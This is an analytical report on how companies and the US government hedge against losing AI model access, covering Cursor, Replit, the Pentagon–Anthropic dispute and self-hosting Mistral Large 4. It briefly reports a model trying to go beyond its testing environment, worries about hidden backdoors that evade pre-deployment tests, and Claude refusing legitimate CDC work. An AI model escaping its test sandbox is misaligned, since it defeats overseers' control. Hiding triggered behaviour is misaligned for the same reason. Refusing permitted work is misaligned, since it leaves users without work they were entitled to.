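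The second hedge is to let customers use their own keys. A programmer opens an account with Anthropic or OpenAI, pastes the account's secret key into the editor, and pays the provider directly for each request. The provider can stop supplying the editor's owner without ending its contract with the programmer. Windsurf added this option for its free users when they lost Claude, and Cursor's users could have relied on it after November. But the programmer may have to pay the provider's standard prices on top of a subscription, and a company with 500 programmers would also need to manage their keys and spending. The provider must also allow the arrangement, and nothing in either case obliged it to keep doing so.

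A reseller can also buy the same model through a cloud company or another firm that runs it. Windsurf already had some Claude capacity from such firms but could not get enough for all its users in less than a week, so it kept what it had for paying users. These suppliers helped because they still had the model, unlike in the Fable 5 suspension. A reseller that wants to rely on them should reserve the extra capacity beforehand, which means paying for computers it may never use.

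### Training a model on an open-weight base

Cursor went further and trained models of its own, which it calls Composer. Training a large model from nothing would cost far more than most software companies can afford, so a company can start from an open-weight model and adapt it:

1. The company picks a base model, downloads its weights and checks that the licence allows commercial use.
2. It continues the base model's original training on a large collection of program code, which improves its knowledge of programming.
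3. It gives the model programming tasks in a copy of the editor, with the same tools for searching files, changing them and running commands that it will have in the product. Software scores each attempt, for example by running tests on the finished code. Training then makes the steps that led to good scores more likely. This is reinforcement learning.
4. It compares the new model with the ones it hopes to replace, on tasks that it kept out of the training.
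5. It rents or buys enough computers to serve the model to all its users.

Owning a popular editor helps with the third step, because the company can learn from which suggested changes programmers keep. But it has to leave its suppliers' answers out of the training data, because providers generally forbid customers from using them to train competing models. Suppliers cannot easily check whether it does, so they have another reason to distrust a reseller that develops its own model.

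When Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not say which model it was built on. A user then found a reference to Kimi in the model's identifier, and Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Cursor executive said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing power spent on the finished model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. That split does not show how much of the model's ability came from each.

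Evidence of Composer's quality comes mainly from Cursor. The company reports that Composer 2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 but lower than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public set of tasks that a model performs through typed commands. There seems to be no independent comparison of Composer with the OpenAI models that Cursor stood to lose in November. Composer would probably have kept the editor useful for routine work, but nobody outside the company can say how many customers would have accepted it in place of GPT.

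No American supplier can withdraw the copy of Kimi that Cursor has adapted, but to improve on it Cursor needs a newer base model and a lot of computing power. When SpaceX and Cursor announced their partnership, Tunguz noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each had computing power, models and a way to reach customers, while Cursor, with $2 billion in annualised revenue, mainly had the customers. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* (2026) puts xAI's computing clusters at more than 700,000 specialised chips.

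By June 2026 SpaceX and Cursor had been training a model together for several months, according to SpaceX's statement in Fortune (2026). The partnership gave Cursor the computers it needed to depend less on its suppliers. It also led to Cursor's takeover by an owner OpenAI did not trust, so the hedge helped bring about the notice in August.

### Replit's change of supplier

Replit, which lets people build and run applications in a web browser, changed its main supplier by choice. In April 2026 Replit (2026) told users that Power mode, one of its main settings, had moved to Claude Opus 4.7. In August it introduced a free mode based on GPT-5.6 Luna and made it the default for subscribers on two paid plans. Michele Catasta, Replit's president, told Fortune (2026) that an 80% cut in Luna's price on 30 July had made this possible. Harder tasks still go automatically to stronger models. Replit's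 *Intelligent Model Routing* (2026) explains that automatic model selection was extended to its other modes a week later.

In October Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told a TechCrunch conference that the company no longer worked with Anthropic. He cited cost, partnership and model performance, and said OpenAI's models did better on Replit's own tests. UA.News' *Replit CEO Amjad Masad says company has stopped working with Anthropic* reports a denial from an unnamed source who knew about the partnership.

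Replit's records contradict Masad's statement. The company added Claude Haiku 5.5 to its menu on 16 October, the same week, according to Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes* (2026). TechCrunch reported a clarification the next day that OpenAI was the preferred supplier and Claude would remain available (menow.fr's *Replit privilégie OpenAI mais conserve Claude*). Replit was still serving Anthropic models on 2 December, when it posted a notice about a fault affecting them (outages.live's *Replit*, 2026).

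Replit therefore changed its default and kept the old supplier as an alternative. It could move work to OpenAI when the price fell, and a supplier that knows this has a reason to keep prices down. The performance claim deserves some caution because Replit designed the tests and benefits from cheaper models. Replit also never had to manage without Claude, so it is unclear how well it would have coped with the sort of notice Windsurf received.

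Replit's customers have different degrees of control over which models they use. Subscribers on the main paid plans can pick a Claude model in the more expensive modes, while the free mode selects a model automatically. Large companies have the most control because their administrators can disable a provider. A large company could therefore stop using Anthropic's models in Replit, as Masad said Replit itself had done.

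## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, turned away from Anthropic in 2026 because of the company's rules, whereas Replit made OpenAI its preferred supplier because of cost and performance. Anthropic would not allow the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials refused to let a supplier decide which lawful operations its software could support. Anthropic was willing to keep supplying Claude with those two limits, but the government ordered federal agencies to stop using it and barred contractors from using it in defence work.

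### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, which sells data software to governments, according to *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the arrangement. Anthropic gave these customers more freedom than ordinary businesses, such as permission to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon worked under these bans for about two years, during which it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

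In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which concerned autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

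The Pentagon's objection was about who makes military decisions. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told the court that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Exceptions make a ban more flexible, but they also give the company's staff a say in military decisions that may have to be made within minutes. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for commanders.

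Amodei replied that the limits covered broad types of use, not operational decisions. The government's main evidence of interference is that an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in an operation while talking to a Pentagon software supplier. Amodei told officials that the company had no objection to that use, and the government has not identified any attempt to stop it.

Michael has since described the limits more broadly. In November 2026 he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin's order records only two restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop.

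### The order of 27 February and the formal designations

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5pm on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company from certain government work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the government would be forcing Anthropic to supply a model it had also threatened to treat as too dangerous to use. Using the act would have been a hedge that no private customer has, but the government did not do so.

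Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic was to use the six months to hand its services over to another provider. The United States was about to go to war with Iran, so the military had good reason to keep Claude running during the handover.

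Civilian agencies moved much faster. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, immediately suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". These agencies had no dispute with Anthropic themselves, and at least one started looking for a substitute only after the order to stop using its models.

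Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it the next day. He relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
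| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in late November | Blocked | In force, with a request for a rehearing undecided |

The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed "as soon as practical", and within 180 days at most (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). That put the deadline in early September.

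### Whether Anthropic could disable Claude on classified systems

Michael set out the government's reasons for the § 3252 designation in a four-page memo on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought the military had crossed one of its limits. He wrote that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

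Anthropic answered with a declaration from its head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, which explains how a Claude model reaches a Pentagon system:

1. Anthropic trains the model and gives it to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors.
2. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it with prompts that imitate the intended work. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests.
3. If the Pentagon approves the model, a fixed copy goes into service. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the copy or shut it down.
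4. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests and approval.

Claude Gov also includes a monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic says that it cannot see the scores and that the tool cannot block a request or alter an answer.

If Anthropic withdrew, the Pentagon would keep a working copy of Claude, unlike an ordinary customer, but it would still need the company for new versions. The two disputed bans existed only in the contract. If the military had broken them, Anthropic would have had a legal complaint, but it could not have stopped Claude from running and might never have found out.

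The declaration comes from one side of the lawsuit, but the Pentagon had access to these systems and strong reason to contradict it. The Pentagon offered no evidence for its claim that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model. Its lawyers stopped defending the claim in California, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government also abandoned it in Washington.

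The government argued instead that Anthropic could hide a change in a future model before delivering it. The appeals court accepted a version of this argument, noting that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks and could in theory supply updates. The court also cited occasions when Claude had refused government work. One such refusal came up in the California case. In 2025, Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, so the episode is limited evidence about Claude Gov, but it shows that a model's training can interrupt legitimate work without anyone switching the model off.

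Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon tests each model and decides when to install a new one. Such tests would probably catch refusals of common tasks, but they could miss behaviour that a developer designed to appear only rarely, so the worry about future models is reasonable. But it applies to every developer, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Replacing Claude with GPT or Gemini therefore changes which company the Pentagon has to trust, but doesn't reduce the technical risk.

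### Two court rulings

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers lawfully. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude under that law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges' reason, that they were reluctant to manage how the military obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

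In August, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and stretched a law about sabotage to cover a dispute over contract terms. Her evidence included the government's own conduct. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract, writing that "we are very close here". By April, officials were also discussing work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin doubted that they would do this with a company they really suspected of sabotage. MeriTalk reported that her ruling permanently blocked the § 3252 designation.

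The appeals court majority read § 4713 more broadly. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions". They held that its motives did not matter, because a company can "manipulate" a product without meaning harm. The courts could reach opposite results because the two laws are worded differently. But the courts contradict each other on retaliation, since the appeals court found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute and did not accept that Anthropic's public statements were the cause.

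The appeals court's interpretation could apply to many companies besides Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the government could now label an online software company a supply chain risk because it can cut off customers who do not pay. Almost every provider of a hosted AI model can do that. The court has not decided such a case, and a judge might well exclude ordinary billing practices. But Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, also thought the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced terms the government disliked.

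Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to reconsider the ruling. It argued that the ruling turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to take the case because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for that prediction. There seems to be no public decision yet.

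Congress may settle part of the question. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported in July that a defence bill would bar the government from designating a domestic company because it declined contract terms.

### How far the phase-out has gone

The Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems in June, more than three months after the order, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September, after the 180-day deadline had passed, that officials were close to finishing the move. The lawsuits may have slowed the work as much as any technical difficulty, so the delay is weak evidence of how long such a move has to take. Still, a customer with the Pentagon's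 budget needed more than six months, even though Claude kept working throughout. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed.

No one seems to have publicly confirmed that the Pentagon has removed its last copy of Claude. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the department was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for "war activities", for supply chain work or for the things Anthropic refuses to allow, which does not rule out other uses.

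The government also wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. April news reports in the court record described the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, starting to use it. In May, Michael treated Mythos as a separate matter because it was good at finding and repairing software flaws. The Pentagon could plan to replace Claude Gov because several companies sold comparable general-purpose models, but officials apparently thought Mythos was worth an exception.

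### The government's own hedges

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers to choose from. Within hours of the order, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified systems. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI later had to amend the agreement, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

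Having several suppliers would not help the Pentagon if they all refused to allow the same use. The suppliers' managements have not taken a joint position, but a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

The Pentagon is trying to reduce this risk through its contracts. On 9 January, Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. The term prevents a supplier from contractually prohibiting any lawful use. But a model can still refuse a task because of its training, and the term does not by itself oblige the supplier to provide the next version. The department would need separate commitments on refusals, replacement models and help during a handover. Large commercial buyers also negotiate similar terms.

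GSA has written a standard clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, for government purchases of language models. It proposed a first version in March 2026, revised it in June after criticism from industry, and issued the final text on 28 September. According to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause has applied to new solicitations since 19 October through a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from the standard purchasing rules for a whole group of contracts. GSA's formal rulemaking continues separately.

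The clause, titled "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. According to Legal 500, it deals with government data, ownership of the technology, subcontractors, security incident reporting and the performance of AI systems. Contractors keep their underlying models, while the government keeps broad rights over its data and custom work. Those rights could help an agency take its material to another supplier. Legal 500's key points do not mention a right to use the model for any lawful purpose or a duty to keep providing it, so the clause is probably a weak hedge against losing a model.

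### What contractors did

Contractors and civilian agencies lost access to Claude because their own government ordered them to stop using it, while Anthropic was still willing to serve them. A contract with Anthropic could not protect them, and neither could a copy of Claude on their own computers, because an order to stop using Claude covers that copy too. Their best protection was a second model that the government still allowed.

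Lockheed Martin, which makes military aircraft and missiles, said it would follow the government's direction and expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single language model supplier. If that is right, its hedge worked as intended. But Lockheed made the statement within a week of the order and has not published any results of switching.

Microsoft kept working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence after its lawyers concluded that it could. Hegseth's announcement had banned all commercial activity with Anthropic, but the government later conceded in court that no law supported a ban that broad. A contractor that stopped all use of Claude on 27 February would therefore have gone further than the law required.

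One Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Trade associations told the court that their members faced terminated contracts, had to re-engineer what they sold to the government, and were unsure what to do about existing products that Claude had helped to make. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. The company estimated that the measures together could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, far more than its agreement with the Pentagon was worth.

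Contractors still have to work out what the surviving ban covers. The relevant clause in federal contracts forbids them to use excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review asks whether this includes a personnel or accounting system that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports military work. Customers are asking contractors to certify that they do not use Claude, but a contractor may not know that a program it bought from another company uses it. Some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely because that is easier than checking each one.

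## Running open-weight models on company servers: Siemens and Orange

The Pentagon could keep using Claude during its dispute with Anthropic because it had a copy on its own systems. Few companies could persuade a developer to give them a copy of a closed model, but any company can download an open-weight one and keep running it even if the developer or a foreign government ends the hosted service. The company must then pay for hardware and staff, which often cost more than a hosted model, and it still depends on others for chips, software fixes and newer versions.

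### What the companies run themselves

Within days of the order against Fable 5, executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and ChapsVision told Reuters that their companies already mixed American, Chinese and European models. Marchandon's *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk* reports that Siemens uses DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, both Chinese, alongside Nvidia's Nemotron and others. ChapsVision uses Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI and Qwen. Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral, DeepSeek and the software company Dataiku, but said it was not yet using DeepSeek in a meaningful way.

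These lists don't show which models the companies run on their own machines, since a company can either download Qwen, for example, or rent it from Alibaba's cloud. Siemens' public material is mostly about products it sells. Siemens is exploring with Alibaba how Qwen could support the software that engineers use to manage a product's design from first sketch to retirement. AI Magazine (2026) describes Siemens chip-design software with AI features that customers can install entirely in their own data centres, and mentions Nvidia's Llama Nemotron models. Chip designs are valuable secrets, so these customers have a reason to self-host even if they aren't worried about losing access to a model. Siemens doesn't seem to have published which models it hosts for its own staff or what the staff use them for.

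Employees of Orange, the French telecoms company, use AI models through an internal platform called Live Intelligence. According to Blackman's *We have some muscle*, the platform runs in Orange's private cloud in Grenoble and supports open models on Orange's premises. It also connects to closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and users can switch between them. The closed models presumably run on their developers' machines or those of a large cloud company, so an order like the one in June would still cut off Orange's access to them.

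In August 2025, Orange announced that it would run two of OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in its own data centres (Orange, 2025). It planned to use them for customer chatbots and voice assistants, for diagnosing network faults, and for support in African languages, and to make smaller models from them for particular tasks. Orange had already agreed with the French AI developer Mistral to host Codestral, Mistral's coding model, for business customers.

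Most of these tasks are routine and involve sensitive data, such as network performance records. A mid-sized model can probably handle them. Orange keeps the expensive models for harder work. Vincent Garnier, who runs data and AI at Orange's business division, said in Fierce Network's *Orange creates internal AI cloud for employees, sells to businesses, too* that because of Claude's price, employees need a compelling reason to use it.

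### Hosting a model and buying it from a host

Orange also sells Live Intelligence to about 150 companies. Those that want a "sovereign" option have to choose an open-source model that Orange has secured. They use an open-weight model but don't host it themselves, so Orange, as their provider, could retire the model, raise the price or end the contract. Mistral is in the same position with customers of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which it has offered since August 2026, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*.

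The arrangements differ in who can stop the model and what the customer still has afterwards. The entries below are based on how each arrangement works.

| Arrangement | Who can cut it off | What the customer has left |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model through an API | The developer, the host, or a government with power over either | Nothing |
| Open-weight model through another company's service | The host, or a government with power over it | The chance to get the same model from another host or download it |
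| Own copy on rented machines | The cloud company, or a government with power over it | The weights, if the customer stored them elsewhere |
| Own copy on own machines | The customer, or a government with power over the customer | Not applicable |

Buying access to an open-weight model from a host is a better hedge than buying access to a closed one, because the customer can switch to another host of the same model and keep its prompts and tests. This avoids most of the work of switching. How well the hedge works depends on the licence. If the developer lets anyone sell access, a popular model may have a dozen hosts. If each host needs the developer's permission, the developer can control how many there are.

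Companies may eventually also be able to install closed models on their own premises. Capgemini, a French IT group, told Reuters that most AI providers were adapting their European products to offer more than remote access, though it called this a work in progress. Such an installation could give a bank roughly what the Pentagon had, on terms the developer sets.

### From download to daily use

Mistral Large 4 shows what self-hosting a large model involves. Mistral offered a preview through its API on 6 October 2026 and released the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Anyone can download them from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

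The company should read the licence before downloading the model. Large 4 comes under a modified version of the MIT licence, a permissive software licence. The company may use the model commercially and train it further, but needs a separate agreement with Mistral to offer it to others as a service. A bank could probably run Large 4 for its own staff under these terms. Orange would probably need the extra agreement to add the model to the platform it sells.

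Downloading a file of about 675 gigabytes takes an hour or two on a fast connection, according to Spheron, which rents out computers for AI. The company downloading the model then verifies the file by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, and comparing it with the one the developer published. A matching hash shows that the file arrived intact and that nobody swapped it on the way, but not that the developer's original is free of faults. The company should also keep a second copy somewhere else, since the model could disappear from the website.

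Next the company needs serving software and enough hardware, which is the largest expense. vLLM, an open-source program, loads the weights and answers requests over the network. Red Hat publishes instructions for using vLLM to run Mistral's previous large model, split across eight chips. A company that already has a gateway can then add its own server to the gateway's list of models, as it would an outside provider.

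The company should evaluate the version it will run. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Large 4 scored 28% as a preview and 41% at release, according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. A firm that tested the preview in early October would have underestimated the finished model's coding ability. Compressing a model to fit on fewer chips can also change its answers, so the published scores may not apply to the compressed copy. The company can test its version with the same set of real requests it uses to test a hosted backup.

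Once the model is in use, staff have to watch for slow responses, full memory, crashes and bad answers, as a provider's engineers would for a hosted model. They also have to replace the provider's safety measures. Mistral warns that the safeguards in its API do not come with the weights, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The model itself does refuse 96.6% of malicious requests in Mistral's own tests. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that the company had stopped it. A customer that connects the model to its databases and email has to build its own barriers against this.

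For as long as the model runs, the company has to install security fixes for the serving software, chip drivers and operating system, and check that the model still works. Improvements to the model come as a new set of weights, which the company has to download and test. A customer using a hosted model avoids most of this work but has less control over when changes happen.

### How much memory a trillion parameters need

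A model's parameters have to fit in the memory of the graphics chips (GPUs) that run it. Large 4 has roughly one trillion parameters but uses only about 52 billion of them for each token. It contains 128 specialised sub-networks, or experts, and uses four of them per token, plus one that always runs. This reduces the computing per token but not the memory required, because the next token may need different experts.

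At one byte per parameter, a model with 1.05 trillion parameters takes up 1,050 gigabytes. Published descriptions round Large 4 to one trillion, so this estimate is slightly cautious. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them, a common number, has 1,128. The model would leave 78 gigabytes free, or less than ten per chip.

The server needs that space as working memory. It stores intermediate results for each token in a conversation so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. This store, called the KV cache, grows with longer documents and more simultaneous users. In an example from Spheron, the weights of a smaller Mistral model take up 294 of the 320 gigabytes on four chips, and the remaining 26 are too few for long texts or many users.

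Some memory also has to stay free for other purposes. Spheron's settings for Mistral Large 3, the previous model, let the serving software use 88% of each chip's memory. On eight H200s that comes to 993 gigabytes, so the weights of a trillion-parameter model would not load.

The company can buy more chips, use newer ones with more memory, or compress the model. Mistral planned 8-bit and 4-bit versions for four to eight of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. The table uses 1,050 gigabytes for the 8-bit weights, about 610 gigabytes for the 4-bit file (Lautier's figure), and about 180 gigabytes for a B200's memory.

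| Version | Chips | Total memory | Weights | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8 H200 | 1,128 GB | 1,050 GB | 78 GB |
| 8-bit | 8 B200 | 1,440 GB | 1,050 GB | 390 GB |
| 8-bit | 16 H200 | 2,256 GB | 1,050 GB | 1,206 GB |
| 4-bit | 4 B200 | 720 GB | 610 GB | 110 GB |
| 4-bit | 8 H200 | 1,128 GB | 610 GB | 518 GB |

A company that already owns eight H200s would probably choose the 4-bit version. These older chips lack hardware for 4-bit arithmetic, but vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* notes that they can run the 4-bit version of the previous model about as fast as the 8-bit version, using less memory. It recommends the 8-bit version for texts longer than about 64,000 tokens, because the 4-bit version performed worse on them. Other developers have compressed Large 4 to between 302 and 378 gigabytes, small enough for a very expensive desktop computer, but Lautier found no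 public measurement of how much this reduces quality.

### When a company's own servers pay off

Cost is the other reason companies consider self-hosting. Orange told Reuters that executives would be "obsessed with cost per token" by the end of 2026, and cited Uber, which had used up its token budget for the year in four months. Owning the hardware replaces a charge per token with a fixed monthly cost, so it pays off only above a certain volume:

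Break-even volume = monthly cost of self-hosting ÷ hosted price per token

Suppose a company rents sixteen chips at $3 an hour each. A month has about 730 hours, so they cost about $35,000. If the hosted service charges $2 per million tokens, the company breaks even at 17.5 billion tokens a month.

Mistral's actual price for Large 4 is lower, at $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. If three-quarters of the tokens are input, the average is $1.05 per million, and the break-even volume nearly doubles. Staff costs raise it further. The chip rents in the table and the salary cost of $15,000 a month per engineer are assumptions, which a company should replace with its own figures.

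| What the company pays for | Monthly cost | Hosted price per million tokens | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 chips at $3 an hour | $35,040 | $2.00 | 17.5 billion |
| The same chips, Mistral's price | $35,040 | $1.05 | 33.4 billion |
| The same, plus two engineers | $65,040 | $1.05 | 61.9 billion |
| 4 newer chips at $5 an hour, plus two engineers | $44,600 | $1.05 | 42.5 billion |
| The same, plus a spare set of 4 chips | $59,200 | $1.05 | 56.4 billion |

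The servers must also be fast enough to process that many tokens. To handle 61.9 billion in a month, the sixteen chips would have to average about 23,600 tokens a second around the clock. If the staff work only eight hours a day for 22 days, the chips sit idle for three-quarters of the month and would need to process almost 98,000 tokens a second during office hours. If they can't reach that speed, self-hosting never breaks even on price, however much the staff want to use the model. A hosting company avoids much of this idle time because it shares its chips among customers in different time zones.

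Orange's *Live Intelligence* reports 25.9 million queries over twelve months, or about 2.2 million a month. Assuming 2,000 tokens per query, that is 4.3 billion tokens a month, which would cost about $4,500 at Mistral's hosted price. For the hosted cost to match the rent for sixteen chips, the average query would have to use about 15,500 tokens. Agents that read long files can use that many, but ordinary chat doesn't.

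These calculations compare self-hosting with renting the same model. A company that replaces a closed model costing ten times as much would break even on the chips and engineers at only 6.2 billion tokens. But most of the saving would come from choosing the cheaper model rather than from owning the servers, and the company could save that money by renting the cheaper model from a host.

The result is different for smaller models such as gpt-oss-120b, which can run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At $3 an hour, that chip costs about $2,200 a month. Six people at Orange built Live Intelligence in a few months, and a team of ten now serves its 100,000 users. A large company that already has such a team would not need to hire two more engineers for each model.

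Self-hosting also protects a company against price rises. Miguel Alvarez, the AI chief at Orange Business, told Blackman that he worries about what would happen if running models became 10 or 100 times more expensive. A company that owns its chips would be fairly safe, but one that rents them might not be, because a shortage that raised the price of tokens would probably raise chip rents too.

A company that wants self-hosting only as a backup would pay about $420,000 a year to keep sixteen rented chips ready, even if it never used them. It would be cheaper to store tested weights on a disk and rent chips after losing access to its usual model. That works if only one customer has lost its model, but if a government order removes a popular model from everyone, thousands of companies may look for chips on the same day. A reasonable compromise is to run a small model all the time for the most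 important tasks and accept a delay for the rest.

### How far behind the backup would be

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the gap on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months.

With the best open models roughly four months behind the best closed ones, a company that was content with its AI tools in June could switch to an open model in October without losing much. It would lose the tasks that only became possible over the summer, which matters more to a coding tool like Cursor than to a firm that sorts letters.

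The gap grows if the company doesn't update its backup model. A model that was four months behind when installed in January is about thirteen months behind by October. Keeping the gap small means downloading, testing and tuning a new model several times a year, the part of self-hosting that companies are most likely to neglect.

Performance also varies widely between tasks, which an average doesn't show. In October the preview of Large 4 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a software development test but scored three times as high on a test of legal work, according to Journal du Net. The finished version ranked only fifth among open-weight models on a general index, while Mistral reports that it lost only to Claude Opus 5.5 in one set of blind coding tests. Mistral has an interest in all of these comparisons except the general index, where its model did worst, so they give a company reason to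 test the model on its own work but not to assume it will outperform the others.

An open model can also be more useful than a more capable closed one that refuses the task. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, said that customers had complained of little or no access to closed models for defending their systems. The safety filters on Fable 5 caused similar complaints. A hospital's security team may get more help from a weaker model that answers every question than from a stronger one that passes half of them elsewhere.

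### What a self-hoster still needs from others

Stock argued that nobody could ever cut off access to Large 4, then softened this to say that cutting access is much harder once copies are all over the internet. He is right about the copies that companies already hold, but his argument applies only to the current version.

Mistral has already tightened its licence terms, and it could tighten them further or keep its next large model closed. It released Large 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone sell access to the model, but the licence for Large 4 does not. Orange has the same problem with OpenAI, which gave it early access to gpt-oss but has no published obligation to release a successor. Companies that rely on open weights are counting on at least one developer to keep giving away good models.

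It can't easily continue the work on its own either. Liesenfeld (2025), in the European Open Source AI Index, criticised Mistral for publishing the weights of Large 3 but not the training data. Without the data, outsiders can't repeat the training or properly check what the model learned. They can adapt the model with their own examples, as Cursor did with Kimi, but this doesn't bring the underlying model up to date.

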